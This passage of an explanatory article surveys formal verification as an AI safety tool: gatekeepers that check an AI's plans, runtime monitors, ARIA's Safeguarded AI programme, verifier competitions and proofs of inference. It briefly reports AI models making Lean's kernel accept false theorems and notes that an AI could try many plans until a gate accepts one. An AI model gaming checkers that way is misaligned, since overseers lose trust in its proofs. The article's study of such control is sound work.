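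Buzzard thinks that, for now, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The classification is an exact list, so a wrong definition of one of its groups would most likely have made the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument is fair for a list that mathematicians already believe is complete, but it would be much weaker for a new conjecture, which a wrong definition might make easier to prove.

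## Certificates for code and actions produced by AI systems

A mathematical statement such as the Riemann hypothesis is about fully defined objects. AI systems also write software, drive cars and operate laboratory equipment, and for these tasks the question is usually whether the result will do harm. A checker can help only after somebody has written down the object, the property it should have, and the assumptions that link both to the world. The claim that "the AI system is safe" can't be checked on its own because it leaves all three unspecified. For a login program written by an AI model, the object is the code, and the property might be that nobody can log in without a valid password. The assumptions describe how the processor carries out instructions and what an attacker can do.

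### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this requirement into a general plan for AI safety. A world model describes how the environment responds to what the AI system does, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, and producing it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself.

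Their main argument for this plan is that testing alone can't give high confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

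Dalrymple and colleagues work through several applications, including these:

| Task | Safety specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program from the language C into Rust | The new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security hole | Permitted inputs, and what an attacker can do |
| Drive a car | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core set for unfamiliar situations | The car, the road, the weather and other road users |
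| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison | How the structure of a molecule relates to disease |

The first task is close to ordinary software verification, but the last one depends on biology that nobody fully understands.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building formal safety checks into machines. A drone or a DNA synthesiser would contain secure hardware that tests each action against a formal specification before carrying it out. Graphics chips, which run most AI models, would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance. This extends proof-carrying code from memory safety to any requirement that people can formalize. The paper divides the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. Tegmark and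 Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI systems.

They also expect that most programs people deploy this way will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. A network would discover a method, and ordinary code would carry it out. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool wrote out the network's method as a Python program, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly.

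Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument on the fact that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem. This is true mathematically, but in 2026 AI models found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false theorems. Anyone who builds a machine that relies on a proof checker therefore needs a way to replace the checker when someone finds a fault, without letting attackers replace it too.

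### Checking a plan before the car carries it out

Suppose an AI system is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and a lorry has broken down 80 m ahead. The system proposes one short plan at a time, and a small program, the gate, decides whether the car carries it out. The specification is that the car never hits the lorry. In the world model, the brakes start to work 0.5 seconds after the gate triggers them and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second.

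Under these assumptions the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes work and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while they slow it down, so it needs 50 m to stop. The gate accepts a plan only if the car could still stop in time afterwards:

1. The AI system proposes holding 20 m/s for one second. That would leave 60 m, which is more than 50 m, so the gate accepts.
2. The AI system proposes the same plan again. That would leave only 40 m, so the gate refuses and brakes.
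3. The car stops after 50 m, 10 m short of the lorry.

The gate can refuse safely because it confirmed, when it accepted the first plan, that the car could stop from 60 m. This doesn't depend on how the AI system chose its plans. With one stationary lorry the gate can do the arithmetic itself, but in heavy traffic the AI system might have to supply a certificate with each plan.

If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 3 m/s every second, stopping takes 10 + 400/6, or about 77 m. The gate still accepts the first plan and brakes 60 m from the lorry. After the 10 m delay the car has 50 m left, and it hits the lorry at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The proof that 50 m is enough was valid, but it assumed stronger braking than the wet road allows.

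Andrew Dickson raised this as the first of five objections in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and will at best guarantee rough approximations of an AI system's behavior in the physical world, over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal errors in the landing software, but no proof covered the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

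Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. An engineer or a regulator can read "5 m/s every second" and ask whether it holds in rain, whereas a report of a million trouble-free miles may not mention that most of them were dry. I think that is an advantage, but only if somebody asks the question.

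They also want world models to allow for uncertainty. If the model assumes only that the brakes slow the car by at least 3 m/s every second, the gate rejects the first plan and brakes at once, and the car stops with about 3 m to spare. But to allow for ice, the model might have to assume only 1 m/s every second. The car would then need 210 m to stop, so it could hardly drive at 20 m/s in traffic.

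Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for cases where the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-second steps and an ε of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 70 per cent after an hour. Someone also has to estimate ε, probably by testing. As with a faulty proof checker, an estimate based on ordinary plans may be too low for an AI system that tries thousands of plans until the gate accepts one.

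Their other safeguard is a monitor that watches for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs. A car's controller can't just switch itself off, so the monitor needs a backup that can bring the car to a safe state. In the example, the monitor could subtract the distance to the lorry from the braking distance the model predicts. When the brakes start to work, the difference is 40 − 50 = −10 m, and it stays at −10 m if the brakes perform as the model assumes. On the wet road it rises by 0.4 m for every metre the car travels, so the monitor soon detects the error. But the brakes are already fully on, so a backup could do nothing more. The monitor has to detect the wet road earlier to be useful, perhaps from the wheels slipping at the last junction.

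### Viruses, people and other things that are hard to model

Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating both for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which the researchers had chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson's third objection is that nobody could collect the data needed to start such a model. A Google project to map a human brain had covered about a millionth of one, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what the proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

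One reader replied that nobody needed to make the claim Dickson was attacking. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Proving that a machine always compares orders with a list of dangerous sequences looks feasible and doesn't require simulating a human body. But the comparison would not catch a new virus missing from the list, or stop someone from ordering harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and joining them.

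This narrower guarantee is worth having. But Dickson was criticizing an actual proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, which requires the missing biology.

People are hard to model too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This can work on the road, where a proof can cover every strength at which the driver in front might brake, up to some physical limit. It works much less well for a chatbot, because people can do almost anything with an answer. Dickson asks whose mind a developer would have to model to prove that an answer won't misinform anyone. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "never give harmful advice" would need an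 extremely detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

His fourth objection is that AI will not remove these obstacles soon enough. He accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but thinks the greatest difficulties are in the models and specifications, on which human experts have already spent millions of hours. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs for experts to check, or look for cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. The most impressive results since then have mostly been proofs of statements that people had already formalized, such as the Riemann hypothesis. These results are weak evidence that AI can also build an accurate model of a human body.

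### What became of the gatekeeper plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme launched by Dalrymple at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers", such as the gate in the braking example. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the programme was funding nine teams to develop such guarantees for safety-critical uses.

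Later that year the programme dropped its plan to spend £18 million on a team that would train specialised AI models to use its tools. ARIA (2025) explains that it would probably have rejected every applicant, because it now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the money to the tools. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but will complete the first. Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper and has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

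For now, work on these certificates mostly concerns software. By December 2026, ARIA's programme was spending £22 million on eight projects to prove production software and hardware secure, according to *Safeguarded AI*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The funding announcement, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, compares the task with the worldwide effort to repair computers before the year 2000. The programme ends in late 2027.

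The gatekeeper plan may still be technically possible, but a gate protects people only from AI systems that have to pass through it. ARIA had hoped that the riskiest models would not become openly available, but now says that events have proved otherwise. Anyone can run an open model without a gate unless every powerful chip enforces the check, as Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. That would require worldwide standards.

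Software has a better record. Ammann points to an earlier American defence programme, HACMS, in which verified components, including the small operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. The proofs made the helicopter's software much harder to hijack, though they didn't guarantee that the helicopter would never crash. Among the critics, Dickson recommends more of this work for power plants and water treatment, and Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of it, though he doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety itself.

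### AI models that write programs with proofs

Proofs about software used to take so much work that only a few landmark systems had them. Language models have changed this. In September 2025, Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks differ between the languages, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The rates for Dafny and Verus are probably higher partly because these tools leave much of the proving to an automatic solver, which the user has to trust, whereas Lean requires a proof that its kernel can check. The benchmark supplied the specifications, which somebody has to write in a real project.

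*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a much larger project. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, spent five weeks directing five AI agents, all Claude models on consumer subscriptions. The agents formalized a large body of number theory, then built a verified compiler, a small system for running several programs at once, and a processor design. Hickey read none of the proofs and focused on the statements being proved and the design decisions.

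For each piece of work, the agents had to deliver an implementation, a specification, a proof, tests and a simplified restatement of the specification. Lean's kernel checks that the specification implies the restatement, so someone who reads only the restatement may underestimate what the agents proved but can't overestimate it. This seems a good way to deal with long, unreadable specifications, provided the restatement covers everything the reader cares about.

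Hickey measured resource use only near the end of the project, over 4.9 days in which the agents produced about 28 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) and added 56,951 lines of Lean. That is roughly 490 tokens a line, although Hickey gives 376, perhaps because he counted only some of the tokens. He worked for about 37 of those 117 hours himself. He gives no price per theorem because his subscriptions didn't record one. He also withdrew an estimate of the added cost of verification after a second measurement differed from the first by a factor of 52.

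The project took one person weeks, while comparable systems such as seL4 took expert teams years. But it is a single case, reported by an expert who designed the method and measured the results with the help of the same agents. His error log is perhaps more informative than the speed. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof got into the mathematical record, but the log of other errors reached number 256 in two weeks, including overstated measurements, outdated citations and statements with the wrong types.

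### From a theorem to a chip

The processor design passed through several stages on its way to the manufacturer, and Hickey is careful to say how the project checked each one:

| Stage | What checks it |
|---|---|
| From the specification to generated hardware descriptions | Lean's kernel |
| From those descriptions to the Verilog files (Verilog is a language for describing circuits) that the design tools read | A SAT solver |
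| Synthesis, which turns Verilog into a network of logic gates | A comparison circuit that signals any difference between two versions |
| From the Verilog files to the finished network | A SAT solver |
| From the finished design to a physical chip | Nothing yet |

In the SAT stages, the solver searches for an input on which the two versions behave differently, and if none exists, they are equivalent. These stages depend on the correctness of the solver and of the program that turns circuits into clauses. The solver could supply a refutation for a small checker to replay, but someone would still have to verify the translation into clauses. Hickey explains that Lean's kernel could not check these stages because no public tool could import arbitrary Verilog into Lean. Different agents built the checkers, which disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them.

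Lean's kernel also checked only part of the chip. The design of 10 August had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288 (32 per cent) came from hardware descriptions that the kernel had checked, and the other 614 came from Verilog that the agents had written directly. Hickey then submitted a revised design with 1,468 flip-flops. He gives no such percentage for it, but the kernel-checked parts supply only 13 per cent of its logic cells. An error in the rest could make the processor misbehave, however good the proofs for the checked parts are.

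The chip itself should arrive in May 2027, which leads to Dickson's fifth objection. Even if a machine comes with a valid proof, its owner may not know whether the proof describes that particular machine, which could have manufacturing defects or hidden changes. Dickson thinks that such guarantees would require intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to permit. Hickey's proofs don't cover the physics of the chip, and his method requires stating this limit openly.

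The objection has a fairly good answer for programs that people run themselves. A user can compile the verified source code and confirm that the result matches the program on the computer, much as people compared their builds of the Riemann proof. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't do that, because only the company can inspect its servers. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it, so a valid signature would show that the device is intact. Users would then have to trust the manufacturer and the design of the tamper detector. In Ammann's plan, this is an open problem that will probably require adapting existing work on cryptography and supply chains.

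## Certificates about a neural network itself

Hickey's agents proved facts about programs they had written. A trained neural network is also a program, but training, rather than a programmer, sets its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can learn much by reading them. But they are ordinary numbers in a file, so a claim about what they compute can be a precise mathematical statement. Researchers can now certify that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in some region, that a very small network has at least a certain accuracy, and that a particular output came from particular weights.

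### Bounding the output

Neural network verification means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

ReLU, a function that many networks use, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If we call the two terms a and b, then setting x1 to 0.9 and x2 to 0.2 makes a 0.7, b 0 and y 0.7. Testing can't prove that y never exceeds 1.5, because there are infinitely many inputs.

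Interval arithmetic gives a quick bound. The difference of two numbers between 0 and 1 lies between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation ignores that a and b can never both be positive.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives a better bound. If x1 is at least x2, then b is 0 and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is at most x2, then a is 0 and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the claim holds.

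A verifier can turn this argument into a certificate. It assumes that some input gives a y of at least 1.5 and derives a contradiction in each case. Verifiers arrange the cases as a tree, so each final case is called a leaf. For each leaf, the certificate lists numbers by which to multiply the known equations before adding them up:

| | Leaf 1: x1 ≥ x2 | Leaf 2: x1 ≤ x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | y − a − b = 0 | y − a − b = 0 |
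| | a − x1 + x2 = 0 | b − x2 + x1 = 0 |
| | b = 0 | a = 0 |
| Multipliers | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum | y − x1 + x2 = 0 | y − x2 + x1 = 0 |
| Least value of the left side | 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5 |

An expression that is at least 0.5 can't equal 0, so neither leaf contains an input for which y is 1.5 or more. The checker adds the equations, computes the smallest possible value of the sum from the bounds on each variable, and confirms that the two leaves cover every input. If the multipliers for leaf 1 were 1, 1 and 0, the sum would be y − b − x1 + x2 = 0. The upper bound on b from interval arithmetic is 1, so the left side could be as low as −0.5. The checker would reject this certificate because the bounds don't rule out a sum of 0.

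The method works for larger networks because every leaf contains only linear equations and limits on the variables. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that, by the Farkas lemma, if such constraints have no solution, there is always a list of multipliers that proves it.

A counterexample is enough to refute a false claim, so no tree is needed. For example, the inputs 1 and 0 disprove the claim that y never exceeds 0.9 because they give y = 1, and the checker only has to run the network on them.

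### Why some proofs must be long

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input breaks a stated property of a ReLU network. This means that the problem is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it. The four contradictory clauses from the SAT example show how such a translation works. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause x ∨ y fails only when x and y are both 0, and that is the only case in which ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 instead of 0. One such term for each clause gives a network that counts failed clauses:

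ReLU(1 − x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y − 1)

The two middle terms are the network from the worked example. The clauses have a solution exactly when some choice of 0s and 1s makes the sum 0. Setting both inputs to 1/2 also makes the sum 0, so the translation needs a few extra neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1. A method that quickly verified every network would therefore quickly solve every SAT problem, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

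The number of cases can also grow very fast. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0, so a network with 300 of them could need up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. A verifier usually rules out most of these in bulk, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the proof grows with it, much as SAT refutations can.

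Verifiers can often avoid splitting by using tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. In the worked example, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from 0 (at −1) to 1 (at 1). So a is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and b is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. When these limits are added, x1 and x2 cancel, leaving y ≤ 1 without a split. Linear bound propagation carries such lines through a whole network, layer by layer. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, so the verifier still splits, but only where it needs to.

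### Verifiers that show their work

Neural network verifiers are complicated programs that run on graphics chips, which makes them good candidates for certificates. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified the verifier Marabou to record its proof tree as it searches, with a list of multipliers for each leaf. The proof doesn't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search, so a mistake there could lead to a correct proof about the wrong problem. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production also worked with only some of the tool's features.

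Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and calculates with rounded numbers, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. They would like checkers to be proven sound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) partly achieves this. Imandra is a programming language in which one can also prove theorems, and the core of the checker comes with a proof that a valid list of multipliers rules out a counterexample.

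Proofs can also help the verifier search. *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that uses proofs to learn clauses, as a SAT solver does, so that it doesn't repeat a failed line of search.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems, and each team chooses among several types of rented computer that cost the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, judging 1,982 properties true and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. In most of the problems, the verifier must determine whether a small change to the input could change the network's answer.

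| Networks | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft problems took between seconds and days when researchers first posed them, and α,β-CROWN now solves most of them within a few seconds. Size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since the vision transformers in the table are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16 but were much harder to verify. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, multiplies computed values by each other and uses functions harder to bound than ReLU. The figure of 123 understates how often verification succeeds, because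 the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the vision transformer benchmark, left out images that a simpler method could easily verify. Each of the 18 VGGNet-16 problems concerns one photograph, and the allowed changes range from a single pixel value to all 150,528.

Developers can train a network to allow tighter proofs about it, but networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66 per cent, it is also provably correct after any change of up to 2 steps in 255 to each colour value. When the proofs had to cover changes of up to 8 steps, the best networks in the benchmark classified less than 58 per cent of images correctly and were provably correct for about 35 per cent.

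The competition doesn't yet require certificates. If a tool reports that a property fails, it must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run. If it reports that a property holds, it gets the points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, so nobody was likely to catch a mistake. ACT received the top score for that benchmark, although it had given ten wrong answers elsewhere. SobolBox also received points for its positive verdicts, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

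Two benchmarks provide a partial safeguard. One consists of SAT problems with known answers, translated into networks in roughly the way described above. The other includes counterexamples that its designers hid so that ordinary searches would miss them. These hidden counterexamples exposed eight wrong verdicts by the tool NeuralSAT and one by α,β-CROWN.

Second place went to Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, including on the two benchmarks with known answers. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from testing, and an AI model wrote the code. If Vibecheck produced certificates, people could check its answers without having to trust the program. Ladner and colleagues call a requirement for proofs "a longer term goal".

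### From classifiers to language models

The competition's benchmark closest to a language model is safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists, for example to recognise whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The designers paraphrased each question in many ways and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, showing that the classifier was right throughout the box in 418 and wrong somewhere in it in 662.

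A successful proof covers only the small classifier. If the language model maps some unforeseen paraphrase to a point outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to that paraphrase. Verifying the language model itself would be much harder, partly because it is a transformer and partly because nobody has a formal description of "every way to ask this question".

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, when its internal representation of the input changes slightly. But the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 per cent of predictions at one size of change, but tests showed that some certifications were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40 per cent, and 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model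 found no errors. Choosing the factor this way may be sensible engineering, but it doesn't prove that the certifications are correct, because further tests could still find errors.

Kimi K2, an openly published model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models. So proofs about output bounds currently exist only for models thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and they cover small changes to single inputs rather than a model's general behaviour.

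### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts it again. The output should equal the input, but on a computer an input of 1 gives 0. A proof that the output is at least 0.9 whenever the input is at least 0.9 would therefore be correct for real numbers but wrong about the network as it runs. Real networks rarely behave this badly, but they do billions of additions, and the rounding can depend on the order in which a chip does them. In 2020, researchers showed that one can exploit such errors to find inputs that refute supposedly proven robustness.

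The competition changed its rules because of this problem. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, to allow for rounding. In the worked example, y ≤ 1 is true, but the inputs 1.0001 and 0, slightly outside the permitted region, give 1.0001. One tool could therefore prove a property and another refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer can't be used to penalise a tool that claimed the opposite.

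Rounding is one of several ways in which the network that someone verifies can differ from the one that runs. Developers usually build a network in one program, export it to a file format and give that file to a verifier. The conversion may change how the network pads the edges of an image or which version of an operation it uses. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, try to close this gap by defining the network once, inside Lean. Their definition can then be read in several ways:

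- with exact real numbers, for proofs;
- with 32-bit rounded numbers, for running the network;
- with intervals or straight-line bounds, for verification.

An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can still do the search, but Lean checks the resulting certificate against that one definition. Two members of the α,β-CROWN team worked on TorchLean. TorchLean can also express transformer attention layers and train networks, with a proof that its method for computing training updates is correct for the operations it covers.

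The proofs do not cover the fast code that runs on graphics chips, but TorchLean labels each call to that code, so users can see where they depend on it. They still have to trust a substantial amount of chip software to match the definition.

### Proving how often a network is right

A bound over a region covers one neighbourhood of inputs at a time, but one may want to know how often the network is right over all its inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied this for a transformer small enough to understand, with one layer and about 8,300 weights. The model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must name the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

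One can prove this figure by running the network on all 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. That is feasible here but infeasible for a language model. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 word fragments, so there are about 10^47 possible inputs of ten fragments. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Gross and colleagues found that these networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copy whatever they have attended to. For the input 30, 30, 30, 31, the single 31 gets about 53 per cent of the attention, more than the three 30s combined. When the gap between the largest number and the others is wider, the largest gets nearly all the attention.

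Each proof has two parts. A written mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. Running the calculation on one network's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum for that network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gross and colleagues built 102 versions, including these:

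| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace parts of the network with worst-case values | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining terms | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| A simpler approximation of one component | about 2 million | practically 0% |

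The second method works because attention takes a weighted average. If the last number is 7, the largest is 20, and the other two are 5 and 9, the network's result lies between its results for simpler inputs in which the other two are both 5 or both 9. If the network is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, it is right on the original one. The method also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, so it counts some inputs as wrong that the network gets right. This lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points and cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

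The third method uses a trick to handle terms that depend on the same quantity. Suppose one part of the network contributes −n to a score and another contributes +n, where n can be anything from 0 to 63. The total is always 0, but finding the worst value of each part separately gives −63 for the first and 0 for the second, so the proven minimum is −63. The trick moves the predictable share of the second part into the first before looking for the worst case, which makes the two cancel exactly in this example. In the experiment, it doubled the accuracy that the short proof could guarantee.

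The proofs also measured how well the researchers understood a network. When their description matched the network more closely, proofs of the same length gave a higher minimum. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025. An explanation that yields a good bound must have captured something real about the network, whereas one that only sounds convincing can be wrong. But a correct explanation may not yield a good bound, because it can be hard to turn into a short proof.

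### Small errors and worst cases

The main obstacle to certifying larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Their description of a network is never exact, and the errors it leaves look like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these errors, even if it would almost never happen. Suppose a calculation adds up 100 independent errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their total is typically about 10 in either direction, but without further information a proof has to allow for 100.

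Multiplication makes this worse. In one experiment on a one-layer network, Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that together determine which parts of its input the network attends to. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. If each layer of a 60-layer model only doubled the worst-case error, it would grow by a factor of about 10^18 from start to end.

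Better interpretability may not solve this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors don't pile up. They are probably just unlikely to, as 100 coin flips are unlikely to all come up heads. A proof would then have to list the relevant weights one by one, making it about as long as the full calculation.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the project, has pursued a different solution, called a heuristic argument. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described it in their 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated unless somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 errors, it would estimate a total size of around 10, not 100. This estimate is a best guess that later arguments can revise.

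In the tiny ReLU network, for example, if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a and b each average 1/6. If a and b were unrelated, their product would average 1/36. Observing that a and b are never both positive changes the estimate to 0, which is correct. Without that observation, the estimate would have stayed at 1/36, and nothing in the method would have revealed the mistake.

Heuristic arguments therefore can't have a sound checker. A program could check that an estimate follows from the arguments supplied, but the estimate may still be far off because an important argument is missing. This is tolerable if the people supplying the arguments want to get the right answer. A generator biased toward a particular answer could supply only the arguments that push the estimate toward it. However, heuristic arguments avoid the worst-case assumptions that make proofs fail, so they might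 one day apply to much larger models. Specifying what a chatbot should do would still be difficult.

### Proving which weights produced an answer

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet can't see which model answered. The provider might substitute a smaller one to save money, or a regulator might want to know that the deployed model is the one that auditors tested. A cryptographic proof of inference addresses both concerns. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produce that answer from the user's question. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

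Checking such a proof can be much cheaper than repeating the computation. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and one can test a claimed product without redoing it. Take the claim that

| 1 2 | × | 5 6 | = | 19 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 4 | | 7 8 | | 43 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. It multiplies the second matrix by them and gets 17 and 23, then multiplies the first matrix by that result and gets 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed product directly by 1 and 2 gives 19 + 44 = 63 and 43 + 100 = 143, so the product passes. If its last entry were 51 instead of 50, the second result would be 145 and the product would fail. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, this test needs over a thousand times fewer multiplications than the ordinary method. As with the random-prime test for multiplication, a large enough range of random numbers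 makes it very unlikely that a wrong product passes. The protocols for language models extend this idea to whole chains of operations.

The provider's costs are much higher than the checker's. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, one of the best-known systems, on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters:

| | zkLLM | Lightweight protocol |
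|---|---|---|
| Provider's work | 388.3 seconds | a few milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | about 3.4 MB |
| User's check | 2.36 seconds | 0.012 seconds |

A modern graphics chip normally takes a small fraction of a second to produce a word fragment from a model of this size. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same proof for a trillion-parameter model would take over 15 hours.

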